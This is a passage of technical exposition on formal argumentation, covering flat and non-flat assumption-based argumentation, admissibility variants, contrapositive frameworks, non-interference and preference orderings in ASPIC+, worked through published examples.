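*Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Čyras, Fan and colleagues) defines an assumption-based argumentation (ABA) framework as a language, a set of rules, a set of sentences called assumptions, and a function that gives each assumption a contrary. All the rules are strict, and only assumptions are open to doubt. For example, the defeasible rule ring ⇒ married becomes the strict rule ring, ring-is-a-sign → married, where "ring-is-a-sign" is an assumption. *Relations between assumption-based approaches in nonmonotonic logic and formal argumentation* (Heyninck and Straßer, 2016) shows that ASPIC+ without preferences can be translated into ABA. A translation in the other direction already existed, so ABA and ASPIC+ without preferences are equally expressive.

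The contrary of an assumption is whatever sentence the user picks to count against it. It need not be the assumption's negation, and the language need not contain negation. Sentences that are not assumptions have no contraries.

A set of assumptions A attacks a set B if the rules derive the contrary of some member of B from members of A. An extension is now a set of assumptions, and its conclusions are all the sentences that the rules derive from it, including the assumptions themselves.

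A set of assumptions is closed if it contains every assumption that can be derived from it using the rules. A framework is flat if all its sets of assumptions are closed, which is guaranteed if no assumption is the consequent of a rule. In a flat framework, admissible, complete and other extensions are defined as they were earlier for graphs, with sets of assumptions in place of sets of arguments.

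### Consistency relative to contraries

Closure under the rules holds automatically, because an extension's conclusions already include everything the rules derive. The consistency postulates need restating. In *ABA+*, a version of ABA with preferences, Čyras and Toni (2016) call a set of sentences consistent if it contains no assumption together with its contrary. They prove that closure and both forms of consistency hold under all the usual semantics, without requiring transposition. To prove consistency, suppose the conclusions of an extension E include an assumption x and its contrary. Because E is closed, x is a member of E. E therefore derives the contrary of one of its own members and so attacks itself, which no extension does.

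This guarantee can be weaker than it sounds. In an example from the same paper, Ann says that the Dutch would vote to leave the EU in a referendum, and Bob says that they would vote to stay. Let "ann" and "bob" be the assumptions that we can trust each of them:

- ann → leave
- bob → ¬leave

A user might choose "ann-lies" as the contrary of "ann" and "bob-lies" as the contrary of "bob". No rule derives either contrary, so there are no attacks. The set {ann, bob} is therefore the only complete extension, and it is also grounded, preferred and stable. Its conclusions include both "leave" and "¬leave". The postulates still hold, because neither "leave" nor "¬leave" is an assumption and the definition of consistency does not involve negation.

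Čyras and Toni avoid the problem by making "¬leave" the contrary of "ann" and "leave" the contrary of "bob". The two assumptions then attack each other, so the preferred extensions are {ann} and {bob}, and the grounded extension is empty.

Their general condition for ruling out p and ¬p together has two parts. First, the rules must not derive both a sentence and its negation without any assumptions, since no choice of contraries could prevent that. Second, whenever a non-empty set of assumptions derives a sentence φ, the negation of φ must be the contrary of some assumption in that set. Then, if an extension derived φ from some of its assumptions and ¬φ from others, the derivation of ¬φ would attack one of the assumptions used to derive φ.

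With only one contrary per assumption, the second condition is almost impossible to meet. The assumption "ann" derives "leave", but it also trivially derives "ann", so its contrary would have to be both "¬leave" and "¬ann". Čyras and Toni mention a variant of ABA in which an assumption can have several contraries, which solves this. The user still has to declare many contraries. In the married bachelor example, the contraries of "ring-is-a-sign" would have to include "¬married" and "¬spouse", because the assumption leads to both "married" and "spouse". ASPIC+ gets the corresponding attacks by reversing strict rules. ABA doesn't change the rules, so its consistency depends on which contraries the user declares.

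### Rules that derive assumptions

Now suppose that Dan joins the conversation and says that one should always trust Bob. If "dan" is the assumption that we can trust Dan, the natural rule is:

- dan → bob

The framework is no longer flat, because {dan} derives "bob" without containing it. Non-flat frameworks are useful when one belief supports another and both are open to doubt. Čyras and colleagues also need them to represent autoepistemic logic, which models an agent's reasoning about its own beliefs.

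In a non-flat framework, an admissible set must be closed and conflict-free. To defend its members, it must attack every closed set that attacks it, but it doesn't have to attack those that aren't closed. For instance, {dan} attacks "ann" because it derives "¬leave" by way of "bob". But {dan} isn't closed, since anyone who relies on Dan is committed to trusting Bob, so the attacker to consider is {dan, bob}. The assumption "ann" attacks "bob" and thereby defends itself, although nothing attacks "dan".

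The admissible sets are ∅, {ann}, {bob} and {bob, dan}. The maximal ones, {ann} and {bob, dan}, are the preferred extensions. Only {bob, dan} is complete. Nothing attacks "dan", so every set defends it and every complete extension must contain it. Adding "dan" to {ann} would require adding "bob" too, which conflicts with "ann". So Dan's remark settles the dispute in Bob's favour under complete semantics, while preferred semantics still allows either side.

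In Dung's graphs, every preferred extension is complete because adding an argument to an admissible set that defends it gives another admissible set. This result, known as the fundamental lemma, also holds in flat ABA. It fails in the example, where {ann} defends "dan" but {ann, dan} is not closed and therefore not admissible.

A graph that records only attacks cannot represent non-flat frameworks, in which assumptions can be derived. *Non-flat ABA Is an Instance of Bipolar Argumentation* (Ulbricht, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) therefore translates them into graphs that record support as well as attack. *Capturing Non-flat Assumption-based Argumentation with Bipolar SETAFs* (Berthold, Rapberger and Ulbricht, 2024) also lets several assumptions jointly attack or support another. The graph then needs only the assumptions and these two relations to reproduce all the standard semantics.

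### A framework with no complete extension

Dan's remark left one complete extension. An example that Berthold and colleagues published in 2025 has none. It has five assumptions, a, b, c, d and e, and the following rules, where contrary(e) is the contrary of e:

- a, b → e
- e → contrary(e)
- c → contrary(d)
- d → contrary(c)
- b, c → contrary(e)

No rule derives the contrary of a or b, so every set defends both. A complete extension would therefore have to contain a and b, and also e, because it must be closed. But e attacks itself, so there is no complete extension. There is no grounded extension either, since that would be the smallest complete one.

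To find the preferred extensions, note that no admissible set can contain e, or a and b together. The assumptions c and d attack each other, so each can defend itself but they cannot both be accepted. An admissible set can thus contain a, b or neither, combined with c, d or neither. All nine combinations are admissible, and four are maximal:

- {a, c}
- {a, d}
- {b, c}
- {b, d}

The 2025 paper lists three preferred extensions but omits {a, d}, which also meets the definition. This set is closed and conflict-free, nothing attacks a, and d attacks c, which every set attacking d must contain. The omission probably comes from a similar example in the 2024 paper, where a and d attack each other, so {a, d} is not conflict-free. Because d attacks a in that version, a complete extension need not contain a. The complete extensions are {b} and {b, d}, and {b} is grounded. Without the conflict between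 a and d, the framework has no complete or grounded extension.

All four preferred extensions are closed and consistent, but none is complete, because each defends whichever of a and b it leaves out. Complete and grounded semantics satisfy the postulates only vacuously here, because they have no extensions. In ASPIC+, stable semantics was the one that could lack an extension, and a user who wanted a guaranteed answer could use grounded semantics instead. In non-flat ABA, there may be no grounded extension even when preferred extensions exist.

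The loss also spreads to unrelated information. Suppose we merge the five-assumption framework with one about the weather that shares no sentences with it. Any complete extension of the merged framework would still have to contain a, b and e, so none exists, and we lose even an undisputed forecast. Complete and grounded semantics therefore violate crash resistance.

Preferred semantics can crash too. In another example from the 2024 paper, the rules derive an assumption a from no premises at all, and a second assumption b attacks both a and itself:

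- → a
- b → contrary(a)
- b → contrary(b)

Every closed set contains a, so an admissible set would have to defend a against {a, b}. Only b attacks a member of {a, b}, and no conflict-free set can contain b, so no set is admissible. Even the empty set fails, because it is not closed. Adding unrelated assumptions cannot change this.

### Strong and weak admissibility

A different notion of defence might avoid these failures, and Berthold and colleagues extend two to non-flat ABA in the 2025 paper. Strong admissibility, which excluded circular defence in the tandem example, is stricter than ordinary admissibility, while weak admissibility, which discounts unreasonable attackers in rule-based systems, is less strict.

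For the strong version, they first define a set as strongly defended if it is conflict-free and each member x is defended by some strongly defended subset that does not contain x. A set is strongly admissible if it is strongly defended and closed. The subsets used for defence need not be closed. If they had to be, extra support could rule out a set. For example, suppose that a attacks d, d attacks c, and a also derives c. The set {a, c} should be acceptable because a defends c, but the subset that provides this defence, {a}, is not closed.

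The weak version also requires a set E to be closed and conflict-free. For each closed set that attacks E, either E must attack it back, or the part of the attacker outside E must not be weakly admissible in the reduct, which is the part of the framework that E leaves undecided. Suppose that b and c jointly attack a, that b derives d and c derives e, and that d and e attack each other. Any closed set containing b and c also contains d and e and is therefore not conflict-free, so {a} is weakly admissible even though it does not attack b or c.

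Support complicates the reduct. If a and b jointly derive an assumption h that E has defeated, simply deleting h would let one accept a and b together later. Berthold and colleagues therefore add attacks from {a, b} on both a and b, so that one can still accept either assumption but not both.

This definition of the reduct gives them modularization, which means that an extension of the whole framework combined with an extension of its reduct is again an extension of the whole. Most of the other properties they consider fail once rules can derive assumptions:

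| Property | Strong, flat | Strong, non-flat | Weak, non-flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularization | yes | yes | yes |
| Fundamental lemma | yes | no | no |
| Extensions always exist | yes | no | no |
| Preferred extensions are complete | yes | no | no |
| A single largest admissible set | yes | no | not required |

In the five-assumption example, the strongly admissible sets are ∅, {a} and {b}. Neither c nor d can appear, because each depends on itself for its defence. Both {a} and {b} are maximal, and their union is not closed. An ordinary graph would have a single largest strongly admissible set, the grounded extension.

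Every strongly admissible set is contained in every complete extension, if any exist. Strong admissibility still picks out what has a non-circular justification, but grounded semantics no longer does. Another framework in the 2025 paper has two smallest complete extensions, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, c, f}, although its only strongly admissible sets are ∅, {a} and {b}.

Weak admissibility does not help with the five assumptions either. By the definitions, the weakly preferred extensions are the same four sets as before, and there is no weakly complete extension. In flat ABA, deleting a self-attacking assumption does not change which sets are weakly admissible. In non-flat ABA it can, even in a framework whose only assumption attacks itself and is derivable from the empty set. This framework has no weakly admissible set, but deleting the assumption makes the empty set weakly admissible. Under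 weak admissibility, a self-attacking assumption no longer prevents the assumptions it attacks from being accepted, but it still prevents the acceptance of those that derive it.

### Relaxing the demand for closed sets

The remaining option is to weaken closure. In the 2024 paper, Berthold and colleagues propose Γ-closure, which requires a set to contain an assumption it derives only if it defends that assumption. The set {a, b} derives e but cannot defend it against {b, c}, so {a, b} is Γ-closed without e.

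The 2025 paper combines Γ-closure with strong defence. In the five-assumption example, this gives a single largest set, {a, b}, which contains everything it defends. According to the paper's theorem, extensions always exist, there is always one largest strongly Γ-admissible set, and preferred extensions are complete. Modularization and the fundamental lemma fail, though a weaker form of the lemma, which lets one add a defended assumption along with whatever else is needed, is supposed to hold.

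The theorem seems to me to be wrong as stated, because an example in the 2024 paper contradicts it. With the letters changed, the rules are:

- p → contrary(q)
- q → contrary(p)
- p → r
- q → r
- s → contrary(r)

Nothing attacks s. Any closed set that attacks p contains q and therefore r, which s attacks, so s defends p. Likewise, s defends q. Neither {p, s} nor {q, s} can defend r against s, so both sets are Γ-closed without r. Both are maximal strongly Γ-admissible sets, but they cannot be combined because p and q attack each other, so there is no single largest such set. There is also no complete extension, since {p, s} defends q and {q, s} defends p.

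The proof assumes that if a set attacks p and s defends p against it, then s attacks a member of that set. But s attacks r, which is in the closure of {q, s} but not in {q, s} itself. Γ-closure allows the set to omit the assumption that the defence targets. Some strongly Γ-admissible set is still guaranteed to exist, provided that the rules alone never yield both an assumption and its contrary.

Berthold and colleagues conclude that Γ-closure fails for weak admissibility because it destroys modularization. Suppose that d derives c, b attacks c, and a attacks b. The set {d} may leave out c because it cannot defend c, and {a} is acceptable in what remains. But {a, d} defends c without containing it, so {a, d} is not Γ-closed. Weak admissibility uses the reduct to decide whether an attacker can be dismissed, and without modularization, a result about the reduct may not hold in the whole framework.

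Even where Γ-closure yields an extension, the extension violates a postulate. The rules derive e from {a, b}, and then the contrary of e. The extension's conclusions are therefore inconsistent if they include everything the rules derive from it, and not closed if we leave e out. The 2024 paper similarly objects that under Γ-closure we can accept assumptions jointly without accepting something they are sufficient for, which it calls counterintuitive.

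Heyninck and Arieli, in *Semantics for Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation, Revisited*, accept this kind of result openly. They separate three questions that the usual three labels combine: whether the rules derive an assumption, whether the accepted assumptions defend it, and whether anything accepted attacks it. This gives six labels, and every framework has exactly one grounded labelling. In the grounded labelling of the five assumptions, a and b are accepted, c and d are undecided, and e is contradictory, meaning that the rules derive e although the accepted assumptions attack it. This restores grounded semantics, but accepting a and b still commits us to both e and its contrary, although the label at least shows where the contradiction is.

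The 2024 paper's preferred solution keeps closure unchanged but changes what a complete extension must contain. A set E Δ-defends an assumption x if E defends everything in the closure of E ∪ {x}, and a Δ-complete extension is an admissible set that contains every assumption it Δ-defends. The set {a} does not Δ-defend b, because accepting b would bring in e. A Δ-complete extension now exists whenever an admissible set does, and every preferred extension is Δ-complete. All these extensions are closed and consistent. However, there may be more than one smallest Δ-complete extension. The five-assumption example has two, {a} and {b}, so a cautious reasoner has to choose between them or accept neither.

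Δ-defence also means that the empty set no longer has to accept "dan", because accepting it would require accepting "bob", which the empty set cannot defend against "ann". The smallest Δ-complete extension is therefore empty, and the dispute between Ann and Bob stays unresolved. Čyras and Toni give the empty set as the cautious answer in this example, although their own definition, the intersection of all complete extensions, yields {bob, dan}.

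## Assumption-based argumentation over a contrapositive logic

Under complete semantics, Dan's remark settled the dispute between Ann and Bob because nothing attacked "dan". The rules allowed an inference from trusting Dan to trusting Bob, but not from distrusting Bob to distrusting Dan. *On the Semantics of Simple Contrapositive Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Heyninck and Arieli, 2018) takes all inferences from a contrapositive logic, which would also allow the second. Their longer paper, *Simple Contrapositive Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2020), adds a broader notion of attack and further results on grounded semantics.

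### A logic in place of rules

Such a framework has a logic, a consistent set Γ of strict assumptions, and a set of defeasible assumptions, which may be any formulas of the logic. The contrary of a defeasible assumption is its negation. Write φ ⊃ ψ for the formula "φ implies ψ", and ⊥ for falsity, a formula from which everything follows. The logic must meet two conditions:

- It is explosive: φ and ¬φ together imply ⊥.
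- It is contrapositive: ¬⊥ is a theorem, and a non-empty set S implies ¬ψ if and only if, for every φ in S, replacing φ with ψ gives a set that implies ¬φ.

Classical logic, intuitionistic logic and the standard modal logics satisfy both conditions. Arieli and colleagues added the word "non-empty" in 2021. Without it, the empty set would trivially meet the second condition and so imply the negation of every formula.

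Say that a set E of defeasible assumptions implies φ if φ follows from E together with Γ. E attacks an assumption ψ if E implies ¬ψ. In the referendum example, Γ contains three formulas:

- ann ⊃ leave
- bob ⊃ ¬leave
- dan ⊃ bob

The assumption "ann" implies "leave", therefore "¬bob", and therefore "¬dan". It attacks both of the other assumptions without the user declaring any contraries, and each of them attacks "ann" in return. The stable extensions are {ann} and {bob, dan}, and the grounded extension is empty, so Dan's remark no longer settles the dispute. The drawback is that every conflict between assumptions is mutual, which rules out one-sided assumptions such as ∼guilty.

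### Why the extensions coincide

A naive extension is now a maximal set among those that are closed and conflict-free. A maximal consistent set is a set of defeasible assumptions that is consistent with Γ and becomes inconsistent if one adds any other defeasible assumption. Heyninck and Arieli prove that the naive, preferred and stable extensions are all the same, and that they are exactly the maximal consistent sets. In outline:

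1. A set attacks itself if and only if it is inconsistent with Γ. If E implies ¬φ for one of its own members φ, then E implies ⊥, because the logic is explosive. Conversely, if E implies ⊥, it implies everything, including the negations of its members.
2. Let E be a maximal consistent set. If E implies an assumption φ, adding φ cannot make E inconsistent, so E already contains φ. E is therefore closed, and since no larger set is conflict-free, it is naive. Conversely, any naive set is consistent and so lies inside a maximal consistent set. That set is closed and conflict-free, so the two are equal.
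3. If ψ is an assumption outside E, then E and ψ are jointly inconsistent. By contraposition, E implies ¬ψ. E thus attacks every assumption outside it and is stable.
4. Any set that attacks a stable set must contain an assumption from outside it, since a stable set does not attack itself. The stable set attacks that assumption and so defends itself. It cannot be part of a larger conflict-free set, so it is preferred.
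5. A preferred set is consistent, so some maximal consistent set contains it. By steps 3 and 4, that larger set is admissible, so the two sets are equal.

The theorem for ASPIC+ without undercuts was similar, but there the naive extensions could differ from the others. One naive extension accepted the presumption p although ¬p was a strict premise. Here, {p} attacks itself if Γ contains ¬p, because an attack can always use the strict assumptions. Heyninck and Straßer note that assumption-based frameworks in which every naive set is stable were already called "normal". In any normal framework, the naive, stable and preferred extensions are the same sets.

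The first step fails if the logic is not explosive. In Priest's Logic of Paradox, p and ¬p do not imply ⊥. If both are assumptions, {p, ¬p} is the only maximal consistent set. But its members attack each other, so the naive extensions are {p} and {¬p}.

### Complete extensions always exist

Since Γ is consistent, at least one maximal consistent set exists, and it is stable. It is also complete, because a stable set E cannot defend an assumption ψ outside E. E is closed and attacks ψ, so E would have to attack itself to defend ψ.

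The non-flat framework with five assumptions that Berthold and colleagues published had no complete extension, because nothing attacked a or b and together they led to the self-attacking e. Translating its rules into classical logic gives these strict assumptions:

- a ∧ b ⊃ e
- e ⊃ ¬e
- c ⊃ ¬d
- d ⊃ ¬c
- b ∧ c ⊃ ¬e

The second formula is equivalent to ¬e, so a now implies ¬b, and b implies ¬a. The maximal consistent sets are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}, the same four sets that were preferred before. But each set now attacks whichever of a and b it leaves out, so it does not have to contain both, and all four are complete.

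These frameworks can be non-flat even with contraposition, and the fundamental lemma can still fail. Let Γ contain p ⊃ ¬s, s ⊃ ¬r and p ∧ r ⊃ t, with p, r, s and t as the defeasible assumptions. The set {p} is admissible and defends r by attacking s. However, {p, r} is not admissible, because together with Γ it implies t but does not contain t, so r can be added only together with t.

Heyninck and Arieli show that the definitions of naive, preferred and stable semantics need not require extensions to be closed. Dropping the requirement leaves the extensions unchanged, since the maximal sets are closed anyway. The attempts to restore missing extensions by weakening closure are therefore unnecessary here. The question is less straightforward for grounded semantics.

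### How an inconsistent set blocks an unrelated assumption

Take classical logic with no strict assumptions and three defeasible ones: p (say, that there is sugar in the coffee), ¬p, and s (say, that it will rain). The maximal consistent sets are {p, s} and {¬p, s}, so every preferred extension contains s.

The set {p, ¬p, s} is closed and implies everything, so it attacks every assumption, including s. To defend s, a set must attack p, ¬p or s. The empty set attacks none of them, so it defends nothing and is therefore complete. The complete extensions are ∅, {p, s} and {¬p, s}, so the grounded extension is ∅. If s were the only assumption, the grounded extension would be {s}. Adding the unrelated assumptions p and ¬p removes s from the grounded extension, so grounded semantics violates non-interference.

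Suppose now that the strict assumptions imply s. The empty set is no longer closed. The set {s} is closed, but it cannot defend itself against {p, ¬p, s}. This leaves two minimal complete extensions, {p, s} and {¬p, s}, so a reasoner who wants a minimal one has to choose between p and ¬p.

Taking the intersection of all complete extensions avoids this choice. Its original name was the well-founded extension, but according to *Instantiations and Computational Aspects of Non-Flat Assumption-based Argumentation* (2024), authors now usually call it grounded. The intersection is {s} when the strict assumptions imply s, but it is still empty in the original example, so this definition does not protect unrelated assumptions either.

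### Adding falsity to the assumptions

Heyninck and Arieli's first repair adds ⊥ to the defeasible assumptions. The empty set attacks ⊥ because ¬⊥ is a theorem, so no extension contains ⊥. A closed set that contains p and ¬p must now also contain ⊥, so the attacker of s becomes {p, ¬p, s, ⊥}, which the empty set attacks. The empty set therefore defends s, and the grounded extension is {s}.

With ⊥ among the assumptions, the grounded extension is always unique and consists of the assumptions that belong to every maximal consistent set. A short argument shows that the empty set defends exactly these assumptions:

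- Suppose that φ is in every maximal consistent set and that a closed set T attacks φ. If T were consistent, some maximal consistent set would contain both T and φ. It would then imply both ¬φ and φ, which is impossible. So T is inconsistent, contains ⊥, and is open to attack from the empty set.
- Suppose that some maximal consistent set M does not contain φ. M is closed and attacks φ. The empty set cannot attack M, because M would then be inconsistent. So the empty set does not defend φ.

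Every complete extension must contain the assumptions that the empty set defends. The intersection of all complete extensions is itself complete, which makes it the smallest complete extension. The grounded and well-founded extensions are therefore the same.

This repair depends on ignoring attackers that are not closed. The set {p, ¬p} also implies ¬s, and the empty set attacks neither p nor ¬p. The empty set does not have to counter this attack, because {p, ¬p} implies ⊥ without containing it and so is not closed.

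### Disjunctive attacks

The other repair changes the definition of attack. A set E disjunctively attacks a set T if E implies ¬t₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬tₙ for some members t₁, …, tₙ of T. E then implies that at least one member of T is false but, as with gen-rebuttal in ASPIC⊖, does not have to imply which one.

In classical logic, ¬p ∨ ¬¬p is a theorem, so the empty set disjunctively attacks {p, ¬p} and defends s. The grounded extension is again {s}, but now without adding ⊥. In general, Heyninck and Arieli prove that the preferred, stable and naive extensions are still the maximal consistent sets, and that the grounded extension again contains the assumptions they share. It no longer matters whether a set must defend against all attackers or only closed ones.

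The proofs assume de Morgan's rules, which make "at least one of these is false" equivalent to "these are not all true". In intuitionistic logic, the first does not follow from the second, and ¬p ∨ ¬¬p is not a theorem. With disjunctive attacks alone, the empty set therefore still does not defend s in that logic, but adding ⊥ works there too.

Arieli and colleagues report that in systems where individual arguments attack each other, allowing attacks on several premises at once can lead to inconsistent conclusions. Suppose the three fallible premises are that Bob will go to conference A, that he will go to conference I, and that he will not go to both. An argument against any one of them needs the other two as premises. The attacked premise implies that those two cannot both be true, so an argument from that premise alone can attack in return. The arguments that use at most one premise therefore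 defend each other, and together they form a stable extension with inconsistent conclusions. In assumption-based argumentation, the corresponding extension would be the set of all three assumptions, but the empty set attacks that set as a whole, so the set of three is not conflict-free.

### Non-interference

Heyninck and Arieli merge two disjoint frameworks only if the frameworks' strict assumptions are consistent with each other. They prove non-interference for naive, preferred and stable semantics, both for what some extension implies and for what every extension implies. For grounded and well-founded semantics, they prove it if either ⊥ is an assumption, or attacks are disjunctive and de Morgan's rules hold.

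As in ASPIC+ without undercuts, the proof relies on the fact that each maximal consistent set of the merged framework combines a maximal consistent set of the first framework with one of the second.

Heyninck and Arieli state the theorem for every explosive and contrapositive logic, which is too general. The proof needs the logic to be uniform, so that consistent information about other atoms does not affect what follows. Classical and intuitionistic logic are uniform, but K, the weakest of the standard modal logics, is not. K permits the assumption that nothing is possible, which can be written with ⊥ and no atoms. This assumption shares no atoms with "p is possible" but contradicts it. Merging a framework that contains only this assumption with one that contains only "p is possible" gives two extensions, and "p is possible" no longer follows from both.

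The same combination of maximal sets also applies to a third kind of acceptance, which accepts only what follows from the assumptions that all extensions share. Under semantics other than grounded and well-founded, this kind of acceptance satisfies non-interference in any uniform logic, because the assumptions shared in the merged framework are those shared in the first together with those shared in the second. Arieli and colleagues list it as violating non-interference under every semantics unless ⊥ is an assumption, which is right only for grounded and well-founded semantics.

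### Conditions that do not depend on one framework

Borg and Straßer look for the reason why a system satisfies non-interference. In their setting, an argument is a set of premises with a conclusion, all attacks target premises, and there are no preferences. They give three conditions:

- The consequence relation is pre-relevant. If S₁ and S₂ together imply φ, and S₂ shares no atoms with S₁ or φ, then some subset of S₁ implies φ.
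- If premises about two unrelated subjects together yield an attack on an argument, the premises about one of the subjects suffice to attack the part of the argument about that subject.
- Adding premises to an argument never removes a point at which others can attack it.

If arguments attack single premises by concluding their negations, the first condition implies the other two. Together, the three conditions guarantee non-interference under grounded, complete and preferred semantics, for both sceptical and credulous acceptance. They do not guarantee it under stable semantics, where there may be no extension.

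Classical logic is not pre-relevant, because "sugar" and "¬sugar" together imply "rain" although neither mentions rain. It becomes pre-relevant if one permits only arguments with consistent premises, as ASPIC Lite in effect does. Borg and Straßer also prove that one can ignore any argument attacked by an argument without premises. If attacks may target conjunctions of premises, the theorem ¬(sugar ∧ ¬sugar), which needs no premises, attacks every argument that uses both "sugar" and "¬sugar". All the remaining arguments have consistent premises, so non-interference holds without banning inconsistent premises. Heyninck and Arieli's two repairs work in much the same way, since both let the empty set attack every inconsistent set that could attack an accepted assumption.

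For flat assumption-based argumentation with rules about particular subjects, Borg and Straßer count the rules as premises. Pre-relevance then holds automatically, because a derivation about the weather cannot use a rule about coffee unless some rule connects the two. They also require that the contrary of a formula contain no atoms that the formula lacks. Without this requirement, the contrary of "ann" could be "ann-lies", which appears in none of the first theory's rules. A second theory containing the rule → ann-lies would then count as unrelated, yet it would defeat "ann".

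### Shared conclusions and shared assumptions

Preferred, stable and naive semantics select the same sets, so a user has no reason to prefer one of them, but still has to decide how to define sceptical consequence. In the Brigt Rykkje example, let p and q stand for the two nationalities and s for liking ice skating. The strict assumptions are ¬(p ∧ q), p ⊃ s and q ⊃ s, and the defeasible ones are p and q. The extensions are {p} and {q}, and each implies s together with the strict assumptions. However, the extensions share no defeasible assumptions, and s does not follow from the strict assumptions alone. So s is a sceptical consequence if every extension only has to imply it, but not if it has to follow from the assumptions that all extensions share.

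The rationality postulates permit both answers. The conclusions common to all extensions are closed and consistent because those of each extension are, as in Caminada and Amgoud's system. The consequences of the shared assumptions are closed by definition, and consistent because every extension contains those assumptions. Both approaches also satisfy non-interference in a uniform logic. Repairing grounded semantics leaves the choice open, because the repaired version gives the more cautious answer and rejects s.

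The two approaches can disagree only about formulas that are not assumptions. If every extension implies an assumption, then every extension contains it, because extensions are closed. The cautious answer therefore depends on how the user writes the theory. If the user adds s to the defeasible assumptions in Rykkje's case, the extensions become {p, s} and {q, s}, and s is a shared assumption.

Combining two claims in one assumption can have the opposite effect. Arieli and colleagues compare the assumptions p, ¬p and q with the pair p ∧ q and ¬p ∧ q. On both approaches, q follows from the first three. With the pair, q follows from each extension, but the extensions share no assumption. If two witnesses disagree about the sugar but both report rain, a reasoner who relies only on shared assumptions will accept that it rained if the theory lists the rain as a separate assumption, but not if each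 witness's testimony is a single assumption.

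## One rule base under several preference orderings

The assumption-based frameworks described so far treat all assumptions as equally strong. When rules or assumptions differ in strength, the user also has to choose how to compare arguments. Three defeasible rules are enough to show how much depends on that choice. The numbers give their strengths:

- ⇒ a (1)
- a ⇒ b (3)
- ⇒ ¬b (2)

Let A, B and C be the arguments for a, b and ¬b, respectively. B contains A, and B and C rebut each other. The last-link ordering compares only the top rules of B and C. The rule a ⇒ b is stronger than ⇒ ¬b, so B defeats C and the accepted conclusions are a and b. The elitist weakest-link ordering also considers the rule of strength 1 inside B, which makes B weaker than C. C therefore defeats B, and the accepted conclusions are a and ¬b.

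Each case has only one defeat, so grounded, preferred and stable semantics give the same single extension. Both sets of conclusions are consistent, and closure holds trivially because there are no strict rules. Non-interference does not rule out either set, because without strict rules or undercuts no argument about one subject can attack an argument about an unrelated one. The postulates therefore do not determine whether to believe b. The snoring professor and Scottish whisky drinker examples have the same pattern, and in those the choice was based on intuition.

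### Where non-interference counts against last link

Non-interference does discriminate once the strict rules include classical logic. *Rationality and maximal consistent sets for a fragment of ASPIC+ without undercut* gives an example with the same three strengths. Suppose there is a party, which is a weak reason to expect Paul. If Paul comes, Quinn almost always comes too. But the two have quarrelled, so they will presumably not both come.

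- → party
- party ⇒ paul (1)
- paul ⇒ quinn (3)
- party ⇒ ¬(paul ∧ quinn) (2)

Let P, Q and N be the arguments for "paul", "quinn" and "¬(paul ∧ quinn)". Any two of these conclusions imply that the remaining one is false. Under elitist last link, each combined argument is as strong as the weaker of its two last rules:

| Combined arguments | Conclusion | Strength | Target | Strength of target | Attack succeeds |
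|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, N | ¬quinn | 1 | Q | 3 | no |
| P, Q | paul ∧ quinn | 1 | N | 2 | no |
| N, Q | ¬paul | 2 | P | 1 | yes |

The argument for "¬paul" contains Q, and Q contains P. The argument therefore defeats itself as well as P and Q. No conflict-free set can defeat it, so no complete extension contains P or Q. The only complete extension contains N and the facts.

We now add an unrelated rule, ⇒ rain (1). P, Q and N are jointly inconsistent, so classical logic combines them into an argument for ¬rain with strength 1, which is enough to defeat the argument for rain. Only self-defeating arguments could defend the argument for rain, so preferred semantics no longer yields rain, even though there are no undercuts. There is also no stable extension, because nothing in a conflict-free set can defeat P.

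ASPIC Lite deletes inconsistent arguments, which makes the problem worse here. It removes the argument for "¬paul", whose parts imply a contradiction. That was the only successful attack among the three, so P, Q and N are all accepted, and the system concludes that Paul will come, that Quinn will come and that they will not both come. The argument from P and N to "¬quinn" also remains, so even direct consistency fails. Yining Wu and Mikołaj Podlaszewski had used this kind of example to show that their method does not extend to last link.

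Elitist weakest link avoids both problems under preferred and stable semantics. Q now has strength 1 because it depends on P, so the argument for "¬quinn" defeats it. The only preferred extension contains arguments for Paul coming without Quinn, and it still contains the argument for rain.

Heyninck and Straßer use "democratic" for the comparison in this example, which Modgil and Prakken call "elitist". They report that comparing the strongest of the last rules also violates non-interference. In 2021 they left finding a system that satisfies every postulate under last link to future work, and none of the systems described here fills that gap. Cramer and Friese's 2026 theorem assumes weakest link. In Dialectical ASPIC+, a critic could suppose P, Q and N, derive a contradiction and defeat the argument against rain. But the general theorem for Dialectical ASPIC+ does not cover elitist last link,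 because adding an unrelated weak rule can lower an argument's rank.

### Dung's axioms for ranked rules

A different set of requirements favours last link. Dung, in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Structured Argumentation for Prioritized Default Reasoning* (2014), starts from the idea that an extension should give as accurate a picture of the world as possible, assuming that things are as normal as they can be. Five axioms follow, stated here in terms of defeat:

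- Effective rebut: if two arguments each have one defeasible rule, a rebuttal succeeds unless the attacker's rule is strictly weaker.
- Subargument structure: an argument defeats another if and only if it defeats one of its defeasible subarguments.
- Context-independence: whether A defeats B depends only on how the rules in A and B compare with one another.
- Attack monotonicity: replacing part of an argument with an established fact never makes one of its attacks fail and never exposes it to a new defeat.
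- Credulous cumulativity: if some of the conclusions of a stable extension turn out to be facts, the same set of conclusions still belongs to a stable extension.

All four of the usual combinations of link and comparison satisfy effective rebut, subargument structure and context-independence. They differ on the other two axioms.

Dung tests cumulativity with an example about a dean. Deans are usually professors, and professors usually teach. But all deans are administrators, who usually do not teach. The rules have the same order of strength as in the example with a and b. Under elitist weakest link, we conclude that the dean is a professor who does not teach. Suppose we then confirm that the dean is a professor. The argument for teaching no longer needs the weak first rule, so it defeats its rival, and we now conclude that the dean teaches. Confirming one conclusion has changed another,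 so cumulativity fails. Under last link, we conclude that the dean teaches both before and after the confirmation.

A defender of weakest link can answer that we have learned something, because a weakly supported belief has become certain. In the whisky example, finding a person's Scottish passport ought to make us more confident that they like whisky. Heyninck and Straßer prove a more modest property for their fragment, that if every preferred extension contains an argument of strength n for φ, adding the rule ⇒ φ with strength n does not change the results. For reasoning about facts, this seems to me a better requirement than Dung's, because it adds no certainty.

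The democratic comparison violates attack monotonicity. Suppose we know that Eva has only one free evening. We have a reason of strength 1 to expect her at the cinema and a reason of strength 2 to expect her at the theatre, and she cannot do both in one evening. The system concludes that she will go to the theatre. Now add a redundant defeasible rule that Eva presumably has only one free evening, without ranking it against the others. An argument against the theatre can now use this presumption instead of the known fact. Under the democratic comparison, this argument is weaker than its target only if all its rules are weaker, and the new rule is not. The attack therefore succeeds, and there is now also a stable extension in which Eva goes to the cinema. Under the elitist comparison the attack fails, because the weak reason for the cinema makes the whole argument weak.

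### Did ASPIC+ violate consistency?
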